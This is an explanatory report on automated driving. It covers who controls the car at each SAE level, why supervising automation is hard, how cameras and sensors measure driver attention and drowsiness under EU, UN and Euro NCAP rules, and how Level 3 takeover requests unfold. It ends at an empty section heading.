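# Keeping human agency in automated driving: driver monitoring, driver training and external vehicle signals

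## Who is in control at each level of automation

Automated driving is the use of hardware and software to do part or all of a human driver's work for minutes or hours at a stretch. That work is steering, controlling speed, and watching the road for anything that calls for a response. The people on board choose the destination and route. Most automated cars still depend on people. A driver may have to watch the road or be ready to resume driving, and pedestrians and cyclists have to judge what the car will do next.

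The levels commonly used to describe how the driver and the car divide the work of driving come from SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, which first published them in 2014. They run from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car drives itself anywhere. According to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), that year's revision mainly clarified the distinction between Levels 3 and 4.

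An automation level applies to a function under stated conditions, so one car can have several levels. *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (Fernández Llorca and Gómez, 2021), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the example of a parking system that works at Level 4 by day and Level 3 by night. A function's operating conditions, or operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and traffic its maker designed it for. Fernández Llorca and Gómez doubt that Level 5 is a useful category, since any real system will have some such limits.

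*Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of research on drivers' attention, lists who performs each task at each level. The table combines this list with the roles that Fernández Llorca and Gómez assign to the person in the driving seat.

| | Level 2 (assisted driving) | Level 3 (conditional automation) | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers and controls speed | Car | Car | Car |
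| Watches the road | Driver | Car | Car |
| Steps in when the system reaches its limits | Driver | Driver | Car |
| Person's role | Assisted driver | Backup driver | Passenger |
| Person's responsibility for the driving | Full | Shared | None |

### One motorway trip

A driver on a long motorway trip has a car that offers all three levels, and she starts in Level 2. The car keeps its lane and its distance, and some models let her take her hands off the wheel, but she must keep watching the road and is responsible for the driving. Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* describes a hands-free drive near San Francisco during which the car failed to detect a fast-approaching vehicle in the next lane and tried to move into its path. The reviewer grabbed the wheel. A system can't warn the driver about a vehicle it hasn't detected, so at Level 2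 she has to notice the system's errors herself.

Then the traffic thickens and a Level 3 function becomes available. T3's *This level 3 autonomous driving system can do 59 mph* describes Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot system on a test route around Berlin in 2024. Buttons on the steering wheel lit up white when the car met the operating conditions, and turned turquoise a couple of seconds after the driver pressed them. The conditions required the car to stay in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle doing no more than 95 km/h, and the system switched off if there was no vehicle ahead. While such a system is on, the driver may look away from the road. When its operating conditions end, the car issues a takeover request, which signals that she must resume driving within a few seconds.

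Sources differ on how far a Level 3 driver may withdraw before the car asks her to take over. According to Auto.cz's *Samočinně po městě už letos, slibuje Mercedes-Benz*, a Czech motoring report from 2026, she may read but not sleep. Jan Souman, a human-factors scientist at the Dutch research organisation TNO, is stricter. In TNO's *Safe co-drivership with AVs requires advanced Human-Vehicle Interaction and Driver Monitoring Systems* (2024), he also rules out using a smartphone. Under the SAE definition, the driver is also expected to react to certain vehicle failures without a request from the car. Fernández Llorca and Gómez conclude that she must therefore keep some attention on the road in practice. They add that the definition doesn't specify what happens if she fails to respond. UN rules fill this gap with a minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which the car usually slows to a stop by itself.

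On the last stretch the car drives at Level 4, and she is a passenger. If something fails, the car has to reach a safe state without her. She still chooses the destination and can change the route or ask for a stop, though Fernández Llorca and Gómez found no agreed way for passengers to give such instructions. When the conditions the car can drive in are about to end, it can make more sense for the car to offer her control than to pull over.

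Mercedes owners cannot yet make this last part of the trip in their own cars. Driverless taxis from Waymo and Zoox already operate in San Francisco, but the Mercedes-Benz technology chief, Jörg Burzer, expects Level 4 in the company's private cars only after 2030, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. Level 3 is also becoming less available. Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of this year's updated S-Class, and BMW is dropping its equivalent from the updated 7 Series. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) attributes the retreat to high cost and weak demand for systems that cost €6,000 to €7,000 and, until recently, worked only in good weather at up to 60 km/h on approved German motorways. Liability matters too, because the manufacturer carries it from Level 3 upwards. Mercedes-Benz says it is working on a Level 3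 successor for speeds up to 130 km/h, but has given no date.

Level 2 is spreading to more roads and higher speeds. Gazzetta.gr's *H Mercedes-Benz προσφέρει πλέον οδήγηση χωρίς χέρια στο τιμόνι* reports that hands-free assistance at up to 130 km/h will reach German motorways in late 2026, though drivers must still watch the traffic. So for the next few years, most people who use automation in their own cars will probably have to supervise it.

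### Why supervising is hard

*On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* points out that automating the steering lightens the driver's load, which can make driving safer in dense traffic or poor visibility. On a quiet motorway, the lighter load makes driving less safe. McWilliams and Ward describe the relation between mental load and performance as an inverted U, with people performing badly when they have either too much or too little to do.

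Psychologists have studied the second case since the 1940s, when Mackworth began his experiments on radar operators. People who watch for rare signals miss more of them as time passes. Most of this decline, called the vigilance decrement, happens in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off. The decrement is most likely when the task demands little and signals are rare. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of one car on public roads in which the driver had to act only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 70 mph, that means two to three and a half hours of watching between interventions.

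Two mechanisms may explain why drivers' attention lapses. Holding attention on a dull task uses up mental resources even though the task is easy, a condition researchers call passive fatigue. Or the mind wanders, perhaps to ward off boredom, leaving less attention for the road.

*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) argued that watching the road from an automated car has the classic features of a vigilance task, and predicted that drivers in a simulator would show the decline in performance typical of such tasks. In a 2019 study led by Eric Greenlee of Texas Tech University, drivers' accuracy with hazards fell by between 7 and 21 percent over a 40-minute simulated drive, according to New Atlas. Greenlee concluded, in Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), that drivers need to stay alert until the automation is completely reliable,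 but do not.

Most of this evidence comes from simulators. Only two of the 20 papers that McWilliams and Ward tabulate tested drivers on real roads, and people may watch less carefully in a simulator because they cannot be hurt. The road studies had similar results, however. Carsten, Perrier and Jamson (2023), in *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*, a review for the UK Department for Transport, found that drivers look at the road less at Level 2 even when they have nothing else to do. In one study on public roads, drivers using a Volvo system that required hands on the wheel let go of the wheel more often the longer they used the system, and they handled their phones more than in manual driving. Carsten and colleagues think that hands-free systems reduce attention further, because a driver with no physical part in the driving has less reason to look at the road. They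 caution that few studies had compared the two kinds of system directly, and that the hands-free ones were then on sale only in North America, where drivers are more likely than those in Britain to do other things while driving.

A driver who stops paying attention also loses situation awareness, which is her understanding of what is happening in and around the car and what it means for her. Situation awareness has three parts: perceiving the relevant things, comprehending them, and projecting what will happen next. A driver who has not looked at the mirrors for ten minutes may see the lorry in front clearly but have no idea what is alongside. She must regain that awareness before she can steer sensibly.

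Average response times can hide the danger of slow or missed takeovers. In a test-track study that Carsten and colleagues describe, drivers using Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, took their hands off the wheel, against its instructions, and did something else, such as choosing music. When the car told them to take over, their mean response time was no longer than usual, but the slow responses were slower, and three times a participant failed to respond at all.

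A driver can also be wrong about whether she is supervising. *Adaptive automation* defines mode confusion as the belief that the automation is on when it is off, or the reverse. *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, a study of people sharing rides in a Tesla Model X, records an example. When the experimenter asked the driver to turn Autopilot back on, the driver answered, "I thought it was on", and then seemed unsure whether it had steered through the bends they had just passed. Earlier researchers blamed a lack of noticeable sounds when the system switches off, or a status display that draws the driver's eyes outside the car. The Engadget reviewer had a similar problem, because the signal that it was safe to let go of the wheel was a pair of hands on a small icon changing from green to grey, which was hard to see in sunlight. Cars that combine several levels add to the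 risk because the driver's duties can change from one minute to the next.

Mode confusion often stems from a faulty mental model, a wrong belief about what the system does, how it does it or where it fails. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* names wrong mental models and mode confusion as common problems with Level 2 systems, and notes that crash investigators have also pointed to overreliance. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* reports that people's mental models grow more accurate the more they use a system, but Carsten and colleagues found that experienced users also do more things unrelated to driving while at the wheel. Improving drivers' understanding of a system therefore may not make them more attentive.

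### Agency and oversight

In 2019, an expert group convened by the European Commission included "human agency and oversight" in its requirements for trustworthy artificial intelligence. Two years later, Fernández Llorca and Gómez applied the requirements to automated vehicles. Under this one, people should have enough knowledge and suitable tools to understand the vehicle, interact with it and make informed decisions. Human agency in this sense is the ability to make such decisions and act on them while a machine does part of the task.

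In their detailed discussion, Fernández Llorca and Gómez define agency as the feeling of control over one's actions and their consequences. They acknowledge that this feeling, the sense of agency, can differ from actual control. Their example is the placebo buttons at some pedestrian crossings, which have no effect on the signals. The buttons still discourage people from crossing at the wrong moment, because pressing one feels like doing something. This may count as a success for safety, but it gives pedestrians no control. A car that only made its driver feel more in charge would have the same defect.

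Oversight is narrower than agency. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, treat it as one way of supporting agency, in which a human observes an AI system, interprets what it is doing and intervenes where necessary. A Level 2 driver has this duty throughout the trip, but after an hour of uneventful motorway driving she may be less able to catch the car's next mistake. A Level 4 passenger does not oversee the car but can still decide where to go.

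Fernández Llorca and Gómez sort the levels by the human's place in the decision loop. The human is in the loop at Levels 1 and 2, on the loop at Level 3, and out of the loop from Level 4. On the definitions they quote, a system with a human in the loop waits for commands before it continues, whereas one with a human on the loop continues while somebody who can intervene supervises it. A hands-free Level 2 car does not wait for commands, so its driver fits the definition of "on the loop" better.

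They claim that the wrong sense of agency leads either to disuse, where people leave a helpful system off, or to misuse, where they rely on it too much. For disuse, they cite a finding that people with a stronger wish to control the driving are less inclined to use autonomous cars. This is a correlation between an attitude and an intention, so it is weak evidence of what people do once they own such a car. Their argument on misuse starts from several studies that found that the sense of agency falls as automation rises. A driver who feels less in control then disengages, and has trouble when she must resume driving. This is plausible, but a low sense of agency cannot be the only cause of misuse. Boredom or a false belief that the car can handle everything would also make a driver disengage, even one who felt fully in command.

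People outside the car also have agency. A pedestrian at a crossing usually settles who goes first by looking at the driver, which gives her some sense of control. In an automated car there may be no driver to look at, or the driver may be reading. The pedestrian can still force the car to brake or swerve by stepping out, so Fernández Llorca and Gómez place her on the loop too. They worry that if pedestrians know the car will always stop, they may abuse this power by walking out whenever they like and slowing traffic to a crawl. But the car will stop only if it has detected her, and she cannot tell from the kerb whether it has. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian crossing a street in the Phoenix area while the backup driver was watching television on her phone.

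Three measures are meant to supply what drivers and pedestrians lack in such situations. Driver monitoring is meant to keep the driver attentive. Sensors track her gaze, head, eyelids, hands or posture, and the car issues a reminder when she seems to have stopped watching. Fernández Llorca and Gómez want this monitoring to be continuous up to Level 3. Training should teach drivers what the system does, where it fails and how to take over from it. Fernández Llorca and Gómez point to airline pilots, who train at length on their automation, and propose a more modest minimum standard for drivers. The Joint Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) adds that people will need some of these skills before they use the system and will develop others only by using it. External signals, such as a light strip on the car's body, are meant to tell people outside whether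 the car has detected them and what it will do next, since they can no longer read a driver's face.

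## How a car measures the driver's attention

A car's sensors detect physical signs, such as a hand on the wheel or the direction of the eyes, and software infers from them whether the driver is watching the road. No sensor measures attention directly, so any of these signs can mislead. A driver using a Level 2 system on a motorway may hold the wheel while she reads a message, or face the road while she plans dinner.

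### Hands on the wheel

Early Level 2 cars monitored only the hands. A torque sensor in the steering measures the slight twist that a hand puts on the wheel. A capacitive sensor in the rim measures the change in an electric field when skin touches the rim, so it also detects a hand that rests on the wheel without turning it.

Some systems that check for hands on the wheel are easy to fool. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review by the consultancy TRL for Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, mentions weights that drivers attach to the wheel in place of a hand. A hand on the wheel is also weak evidence of attention, because it doesn't show where the driver is looking. Hands-free systems can't rely on it at all, so General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, both Level 2, use a camera pointed at the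 driver's face.

### From a camera image to a line of sight

The camera sits above the steering column in some cars and in the instrument cluster in others. It uses infrared light, which the driver can't see, so it works in the dark without dazzling her.

*Artificial Intelligence Methods in In-Cabin Use Cases* (Rong, Han and colleagues, 2021), a survey of research up to that year, describes how software works out gaze direction from an image. The software finds the face and tracks its landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, from frame to frame. It calculates the head pose, which is the position and rotation of the head in three dimensions, from the arrangement of the landmarks. It then uses the eyes to measure how far the line of sight is turned from the direction of the head. If the head points 20° to the right and the eyes turn a further 15°, the driver is looking 35° to the right.

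The software then converts the gaze direction from the camera's coordinates to the car's. If *g* is the direction in the camera's coordinates and *R* is the rotation between the camera's axes and the car's, the direction in the car is *Rg*. The software extends this line from the driver's eyes until it meets the windscreen, a screen, her lap or some other part of the cabin. On a display 70 cm away, an error of 5° moves the estimated point by about 6 cm, which can be enough to put it in the wrong zone.

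Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their safety ratings, has separate entries in its *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) for "owl" movements, in which drivers turn their whole head, and "lizard" movements, in which they move mainly their eyes. A system can detect an owl movement from head pose alone, but it must track the eyes to detect a lizard movement such as a glance at a phone. One system that Rong and colleagues describe first checks for sunglasses and uses only head pose if it finds them. A driver in sunglasses who looks down at her phone without moving her head would then appear to be watching the road.

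Other software classifies what the driver is doing from the whole image, without estimating the line of sight. In two studies in the survey, neural networks learned to distinguish normal driving and mirror checks from texting, answering a phone and using the radio. This can help detect phone use, because drivers hold phones in many places.

### The EU distraction rule

The European Union has required a system that warns the driver when she looks away for too long in new car models since July 2024 and in every new car sold since July 2026. Shu's *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (2026) reported that the change makes direct driver monitoring standard in one of the world's largest car markets. Other countries may follow, since in March 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation based on the EU's, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning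 (ADDW) systems* (2025).

The EU rule is Delegated Regulation 2023/2590. Its technical requirements, in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023), divide the driver's surroundings into three areas, as seen from a fixed eye reference point 635 mm above a design point of the seat. Area 1 is the roof and everything more than 55° to the left or right of straight ahead. Area 2 is the windscreen and windows, with a margin of 10° around them. Area 3 is everything more than 30° below the reference point that is not in Area 1 or 2. The compulsory warning depends only on how long the driver looks into Area 3, though manufacturers may enlarge this area or add other warnings.

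A phone in the driver's lap is in Area 3. A phone held just below the windscreen may fall within the 10° margin, in which case no warning is required, however long the driver looks at it. Nor is a warning required when the driver turns round to a child in the back seat. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2023) objected to this second gap in a letter on the draft rule, adding that some suppliers considered such movements rather easy to detect. It also complained that the draft in effect covered little more than laps and feet, and left out the dashboard and the central screen.

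The final text partly addresses this complaint. Its list of places to test includes the instrument cluster and the infotainment display, but only "when possible, within Area 3", so whether a screen counts depends on where the designer put it. Under the 30° limit, a screen 70 cm ahead of the driver's eyes counts only if it is more than about 40 cm below them. A higher screen keeps the driver's eyes closer to the road, which is some reason to treat it more leniently, but she can still read a long message on it without triggering the compulsory warning.

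At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn the driver after at most 3.5 seconds of looking into Area 3. From 20 km/h to just under 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. The table shows how far the car travels within these limits before the warning.

| Speed | Limit | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6 s | 33 m |
| 49 km/h | 6 s | 82 m |
| 50 km/h | 3.5 s | 49 m |
| 130 km/h | 3.5 s | 126 m |

At 49 km/h a driver can travel 33 metres further without looking up than at 50. ETSC called it incomprehensible to allow longer distraction at speeds typical of towns, where pedestrians and cyclists are common. It cited research on everyday driving that links glances of more than 2 seconds away from the windscreen to a doubled risk of collision. This correlation doesn't show exactly where a limit should lie, but both limits are well above 2 seconds. The 6-second limit remained in the final text.

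In the preamble to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/...* (2023), the European Commission argued that requirements had to be realistic because drivers and seating positions vary so much and the technology was immature. Suppliers had told ETSC that the draft reflected what was possible years earlier. Suppliers gain from stricter rules, so their claim is not sufficient evidence on its own.

A manufacturer may delay the warning by 1.5 seconds in "non-nominal" situations, conditions where it has declared that the system works less well. At 130 km/h, the car then travels 181 metres before the warning.

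The timer doesn't restart if the driver's gaze leaves Area 3 and comes straight back. Each manufacturer decides how long the gaze can be away without restarting the timer, but must allow at least 50 milliseconds for the eye's natural jumps. A longer look at the road may reset the timer. If the manufacturer sets the tolerance below half a second, a driver can type a message in three-second bursts, look up for half a second between them, and never get a warning. The Commission acknowledges that the rule covers only long visual distraction. It plans to adopt further requirements by July 2027 to deal with intermittent and non-visual distraction.

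These limits may not apply to a driver using Level 2. The manufacturer may switch off the distraction warning while an assistance system is steering and controlling speed, provided that system has suitable driver monitoring of its own. UN Regulation 171, which covers such systems, uses a broader test. Deans and colleagues explain that a driver counts as visually disengaged when their eyes or head point away from all areas relevant to the current driving task, which do not include the dashboard.

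To approve a car under the EU distraction rule, testers check whether it warns a driver who looks at any of up to 14 places in the cabin, from the driver's knees to the air vents. A test driver looks at each place once at 20 to 35 km/h and once at 50 to 65 km/h, each time until the warning comes or is at least 3 seconds overdue. The testers allow half a second for measurement error, so they record a miss if no warning comes within 4 seconds at the higher speed or 6.5 seconds at the lower. After a miss, the driver tries again with a different distracted action. If there are two more misses at the same place, the whole system fails.

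### Measuring drowsiness

A separate rule, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), requires a drowsiness warning and allows manufacturers to infer drowsiness from how the car is driven. Drowsy drivers make fewer tiny steering corrections than alert drivers and more large, abrupt ones, and their cars wander more within the lane. Volvo introduced a system in 2007 that measured lane position with a forward-facing camera. In 2009, Mercedes-Benz introduced one that analysed steering movements alongside more than 70 other quantities, including crosswind and road smoothness.

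These signs are of little use at Level 2 because the car does the steering. Deans and colleagues cite a 2024 review for the American road-safety regulator NHTSA that rejected steering input as a measure of drowsiness for this reason. Steering-based systems also do poorly in towns, where drivers turn the wheel constantly, so the EU rule only requires the system to work between 65 and 130 km/h.

A camera can measure the eyelids instead, at any speed and whether the driver or the car is steering. PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyelids are closed, is the most popular measure in the research that Rong and colleagues survey. A common version counts the eyes as closed when the lids cover at least 80 percent of the pupil. If a driver blinks 15 times a minute and each blink closes her eyes for 0.2 seconds, they are closed for 3 seconds of that minute, and PERCLOS is 5 percent. If each blink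 lasts 0.6 seconds, PERCLOS rises to 15 percent.

PERCLOS is an average, so it responds slowly to a single lapse. A two-second microsleep raises a one-minute PERCLOS reading by only about three percentage points, but a car at 130 km/h travels 72 metres in that time. Systems therefore also need to time individual eye closures. Euro NCAP counts a closure of 1 to 2 seconds as a microsleep and one of 3 seconds or more as sleep.

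To test whether a drowsiness warning comes at the right time, testers need an independent measure of how sleepy the driver is. The EU rule uses the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1, "extremely alert", to 9, "very sleepy, great effort to keep awake, fighting sleep". The car must warn the driver at level 8, where staying awake takes some effort, and may do so at level 7. In the manufacturer's validation test, at least 10 people drive on a road or in a simulator and rate themselves about every five minutes. Manufacturers may use PERCLOS or brain recordings instead of self-ratings if they show that the results are equivalent.

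The pass mark is low enough that a system can miss more than half of drowsy episodes and still pass. For each participant, the manufacturer calculates the system's sensitivity, which is the share of drowsy episodes that it detected. The system passes if its average sensitivity is above 40 percent, or 35 percent in a test on open roads. It can also pass under an alternative criterion based on how much the results vary between participants, which is designed to show that the system works at least 20 percent of the time for nearly everyone. Neither criterion takes false warnings into account.

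### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

A driver who is awake and facing forwards passes both gaze and eyelid measures, even if she is thinking about something else. Researchers call this cognitive distraction, or "mind off the road", and it is the kind of inattention that a camera is worst at detecting. Level 2 makes it more likely because the mind wanders during dull supervision (Section 1).

Deans and colleagues cite studies in which drivers supervising automation often responded late to an emerging danger even though their eyes were on the road and their hands were on the wheel. A car with perfect gaze tracking would have rated these drivers as attentive until the danger appeared.

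According to the survey by Rong and colleagues, researchers have also tried to detect mental load from heart rate, skin conductance and hand temperature, and from combinations of driving data, sound and video. Sensors on the body are more of a burden on the driver than a camera is. In one study, drivers counted how often certain sounds occurred while an eye tracker recorded their eye and head movements, and software learned to recognise the distraction from these movements. But the researchers had set the counting task, so they knew when the drivers were distracted. Nobody knows exactly when daydreaming starts, often not even the driver, so it is hard to train or check a detector for it.

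### Why false alarms are common

A detector can be right about most moments and still be wrong in most of its alerts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a driver is truly inattentive in 1 percent of moments. The detector catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 moments:

- 100 are inattentive, and the detector flags 95 of them;
- 9,900 are attentive, and the detector flags 198 of them.

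Of the 293 alerts, 95 are right, or 32 percent. The calculation is Bayes' rule, with the probability of inattention as the starting point:

0.01 × 0.95 ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.32

False alerts outnumber true ones because attentive moments are far more common than inattentive ones. Catching every inattentive moment would raise the share of correct alerts only to 34 percent, while cutting wrong flags from 2 percent of attentive moments to 0.2 percent would raise it to 83 percent. The share also depends on how often the driver is inattentive. For a driver who is inattentive 10 percent of the time, 84 percent of the original detector's alerts would be correct.

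A timer removes many false alerts, because a brief measurement error or a quick look at the speedometer doesn't last long enough to trigger a warning. The drawback is that the car travels the distance in the table above before the driver is warned. A shorter limit would catch distraction earlier but would also flag more harmless glances, unless the measurement improved. Drivers who get too many false alerts may switch the system off, and the EU distraction rule lets them do so until they next start the car.

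The EU rules require manufacturers to minimise false alerts but, as Deans and colleagues note, set no numerical limit. The approval test for distraction provides a weak safeguard, because the system must classify the test driver as attentive for at least 15 seconds before he looks away. A system that raised false alarms every few seconds could not pass, but one that raised them several times an hour could.

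Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has recommended how many false alerts a system may give per hour of driving and what share of real events it should detect.

| Driver state | Sign | Events detected, at least | False alerts, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | Looking away for 3 to 4 s | 80% | 1 in 20 hours |
| Repeated short glances | 10 s away from the road within 30 s | 60% | 1 in 20 hours |
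| Drowsiness | Above level 7 on the Karolinska scale | 40% | 1 in 2 hours |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 s | 40% | 1 in 100 hours |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 s or more | 40% | 1 in 200 hours |
| Unresponsive driver | Eyes closed for 6 s or more, or no response to a warning within 3 s | 60% | 1 in 1,000 hours |

These recommendations are strict about distraction but much looser about drowsiness. For distraction, one false alert in 20 hours would mean one error in 72,000 decisions if a system made a decision every second. For drowsiness, suppose a driver becomes drowsy on one two-hour trip in 20. A system that only just met the recommendation would give her up to 20 false warnings over those 40 hours and would have a 40 percent chance of detecting the one real episode. About one warning in 50 would be right, so a driver who ignored one would usually be correct, though actual systems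 may do better.

### Measured accuracy, sunglasses and faces

Euro NCAP's figures are targets. Manufacturers report their own results against them, and according to Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure*, its laboratories then spot-check selected parts of those results. Ordinary laboratory tests cannot confirm some of the targets. For example, testers would have to drive for several thousand hours to confirm a rate of one false alert in 1,000 hours.

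Published research gives much higher figures. Deans and colleagues reproduce the ranges from a 2022 review of drowsiness detection, in which camera systems were between 72 and 99.6 percent accurate, and systems that combined several kinds of sensor were between 79 and 99 percent accurate. For systems using only the car's own movements, accuracy fell as low as 62 percent. These results can't be compared with each other because the methods and data differed. Most came from laboratories, and many used acted behaviour such as pretended yawns, so nobody knows how well they apply on the road. China's national standard sets a minimum of 95 percent for detection rate and accuracy, but tests this with a robot that mimics closed eyes, yawning, phone use and other behaviour in a stationary car. Real behaviour is more ambiguous than the robot's, since a driver who appears to be yawning may be singing.

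Deans and colleagues found no published accuracy results from a standard test for systems on the market as of mid-2025, so buyers could not compare one car's system with another's. Suppliers told them that camera systems had improved greatly over the previous two to three years, thanks to better lenses and far more training data, and now coped better with difficult light, sunglasses, beards and masks. The suppliers have a commercial interest in these claims, but they conceded that making a system work for every driver was still hard.

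Manufacturers' instructions show some of the limits of driver monitoring. According to the manual of a 2024 Cadillac with Super Cruise, sunglasses and hats may interfere with the camera. Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, won't switch on if the camera can't find the driver's eyes, or if the driver's glasses are extremely dark, are polarising or block infrared light. Detecting the driver's eyes doesn't by itself show that the driver is available to take over. One retrofit drowsiness monitor comes with a warning that it doesn't work for people with one eye, white eyebrows, or rough scars or wrinkles around the eyebrows.

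Deans and colleagues also list skin colour and how wide the eyelids naturally open as facial features that can cause problems. Narrow eyes leave less of the pupil visible for the software to detect, and a system with one fixed eyelid threshold could classify an alert driver as drowsy.

The EU approval test for distraction barely covers these problems. By default, the test driver has no facial hair and wears no glasses, hat or mask, so a car can pass without being officially tested on a driver with glasses or a beard. The manufacturer must supply evidence that the system works for a representative part of the EU's drivers, but only within limitations that the manufacturer itself has declared. Euro NCAP is more demanding and asks for evidence across a range of ages, body heights, skin complexions and eyelid openings, and with different lighting, eyewear and facial hair.

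Functions respond differently when the camera can't see the driver's eyes. Super Cruise, BlueCruise and Drive Pilot won't switch on, which is safe but excludes anyone whose face or glasses the camera can't handle. With the compulsory distraction warning, the car has to remain drivable. If the warning temporarily stops working properly because the system can't detect enough of the driver's face, the EU rule allows the manufacturer to inform the driver either with a dashboard light or only in writing. A driver in dark sunglasses who hasn't read the manual may wrongly expect the car to warn her if she is distracted.

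## Deciding whether the driver can take over

A Level 3 car allows its driver to look away from the road, so instead of warning her whenever she does, it has to establish whether she could resume driving on request. Driver availability means that she is present, awake and able to respond to a takeover request. Driver readiness is the degree to which she could drive well if she resumed now. A driver absorbed in a novel is available, but her readiness is low because she doesn't know whether there is a lorry beside her. The UN rule for Level 3 driving on motorways requires checks of availability in some detail but hardly any checks of readiness.

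### Signs that the driver is available

That rule, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), covers systems that steer and control speed on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It originally capped speed at 60 km/h. The version that took effect in January 2023 raised the cap to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself during a minimum-risk manoeuvre. Mercedes-Benz's planned successor to Drive Pilot (Section 1) would operate at up to 130 km/h.

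While the system is on, the car checks that the driver is in her seat, wearing her seat belt, and available. If she leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car must issue a takeover request.

Availability is harder to establish. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two different signs of availability in the last 30 seconds. The regulation's examples are blinking, eye closure, conscious movements of the head or body, and use of a control that only the driver operates. Manufacturers may choose other signs, but they must justify the number and combination with documented evidence. Requiring two signs gives some protection against a sensor's mistake. A sensor may mistake the rolling of a sleeping driver's head for deliberate movement, but the driver won't be blinking.

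If the car detects fewer than two signs that the driver can take over, or can no longer monitor two, it must immediately give a distinctive warning. After 15 seconds without a suitable response, it must issue a takeover request. A wide-awake driver may therefore get a warning when she puts on dark sunglasses if the car relies on her eyes for one of the signs.

These limits allow a long delay. Suppose the driver falls asleep just after the car has registered both signs. A car that used all the time the regulation allows would take 30 seconds to classify her as unavailable and then warn her for 15 seconds. It would have to wait at least another 10 seconds after the takeover request before starting a minimum-risk manoeuvre. In those 55 seconds, a car at 130 km/h covers almost 2 km.

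Manufacturers can shorten the delay, because the system is allowed to classify the driver as unavailable at any time. The car also keeps driving itself during the delay, so a minute's sleep is much less dangerous at Level 3 than at Level 2. But the signs are poor evidence of what the driver has noticed. Someone playing a game on her phone blinks and moves her head, so the system classifies her as available.

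### A takeover request, second by second

Suppose the driver is reading when the car detects that the lane markings ahead are missing. Under the United Nations regulation, this is an unplanned event, as are roadworks, bad weather and approaching emergency vehicles. The car must issue a takeover request as soon as it detects such an event. The table shows what happens after the request if the driver does nothing.

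| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a picture of hands and a steering wheel, and adds a sound, a vibration or both. Stops films and other entertainment on its built-in screens. Keeps driving, perhaps more slowly. |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning more insistent and includes a signal that the driver can feel. |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts the minimum-risk manoeuvre, switches on the hazard lights and changes the display to look more urgent, for example by flashing red. |
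| Standstill | Switches the system off but leaves the hazard lights on. The car moves off again only if the driver makes it, and the system stays unavailable until she restarts the car. |

Stopping the film removes a distraction only if the driver was watching it on the car's screen. She has to put down a book or phone herself.

In ten seconds a car covers about 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. Braking then adds *v*² ÷ 2*a* metres, where *v* is the speed in metres per second and *a* is the deceleration in m/s². The regulation sets a target of no more than 4 m/s² for a minimum-risk manoeuvre, except briefly or after a severe failure. At that deceleration, a car travelling at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) needs 36.1² ÷ 8, or 163 metres, to stop. The table assumes that the car keeps its speed until the manoeuvre starts, and includes 95 km/h because Drive Pilot reached that speed.

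| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Braking distance at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

For a planned event, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before the event if she doesn't respond. From a steady 130 km/h, waiting for her response and then stopping takes at least 524 metres and 19 seconds.

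An obstacle in the road may leave much less time. The regulation requires a car approved for 130 km/h to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in just over 4 seconds at that speed. A driver who has been reading can't safely be relied on to prevent a collision in that time, so the regulation requires the car itself to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane. It bases the 150 metres on braking at 5 m/s², which takes about 130 metres from this speed and leaves the car roughly half a second to react. If the car needs to brake harder than that, it performs an emergency manoeuvre, which doesn't depend on a takeover request.

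After a severe failure of the vehicle or the automated system, the car may start the minimum-risk manoeuvre at once, which gives the driver less time to take over. The regulation allows the car to fall short of its other requirements in this case, but the car must still aim to let the driver take over safely.

In a minimum-risk manoeuvre, a car that can change lanes must stop where this reduces the risk most, which may be on the hard shoulder. A car without this ability stops in its own lane. Only systems limited to 60 km/h are allowed to lack it. They will mostly run in slow, dense traffic, where a car stopping in its lane is less likely to surprise the drivers behind. The stopped car is still an obstacle on a motorway, so the manoeuvre is a poor substitute for a driver who responds.

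### Taking back the wheel

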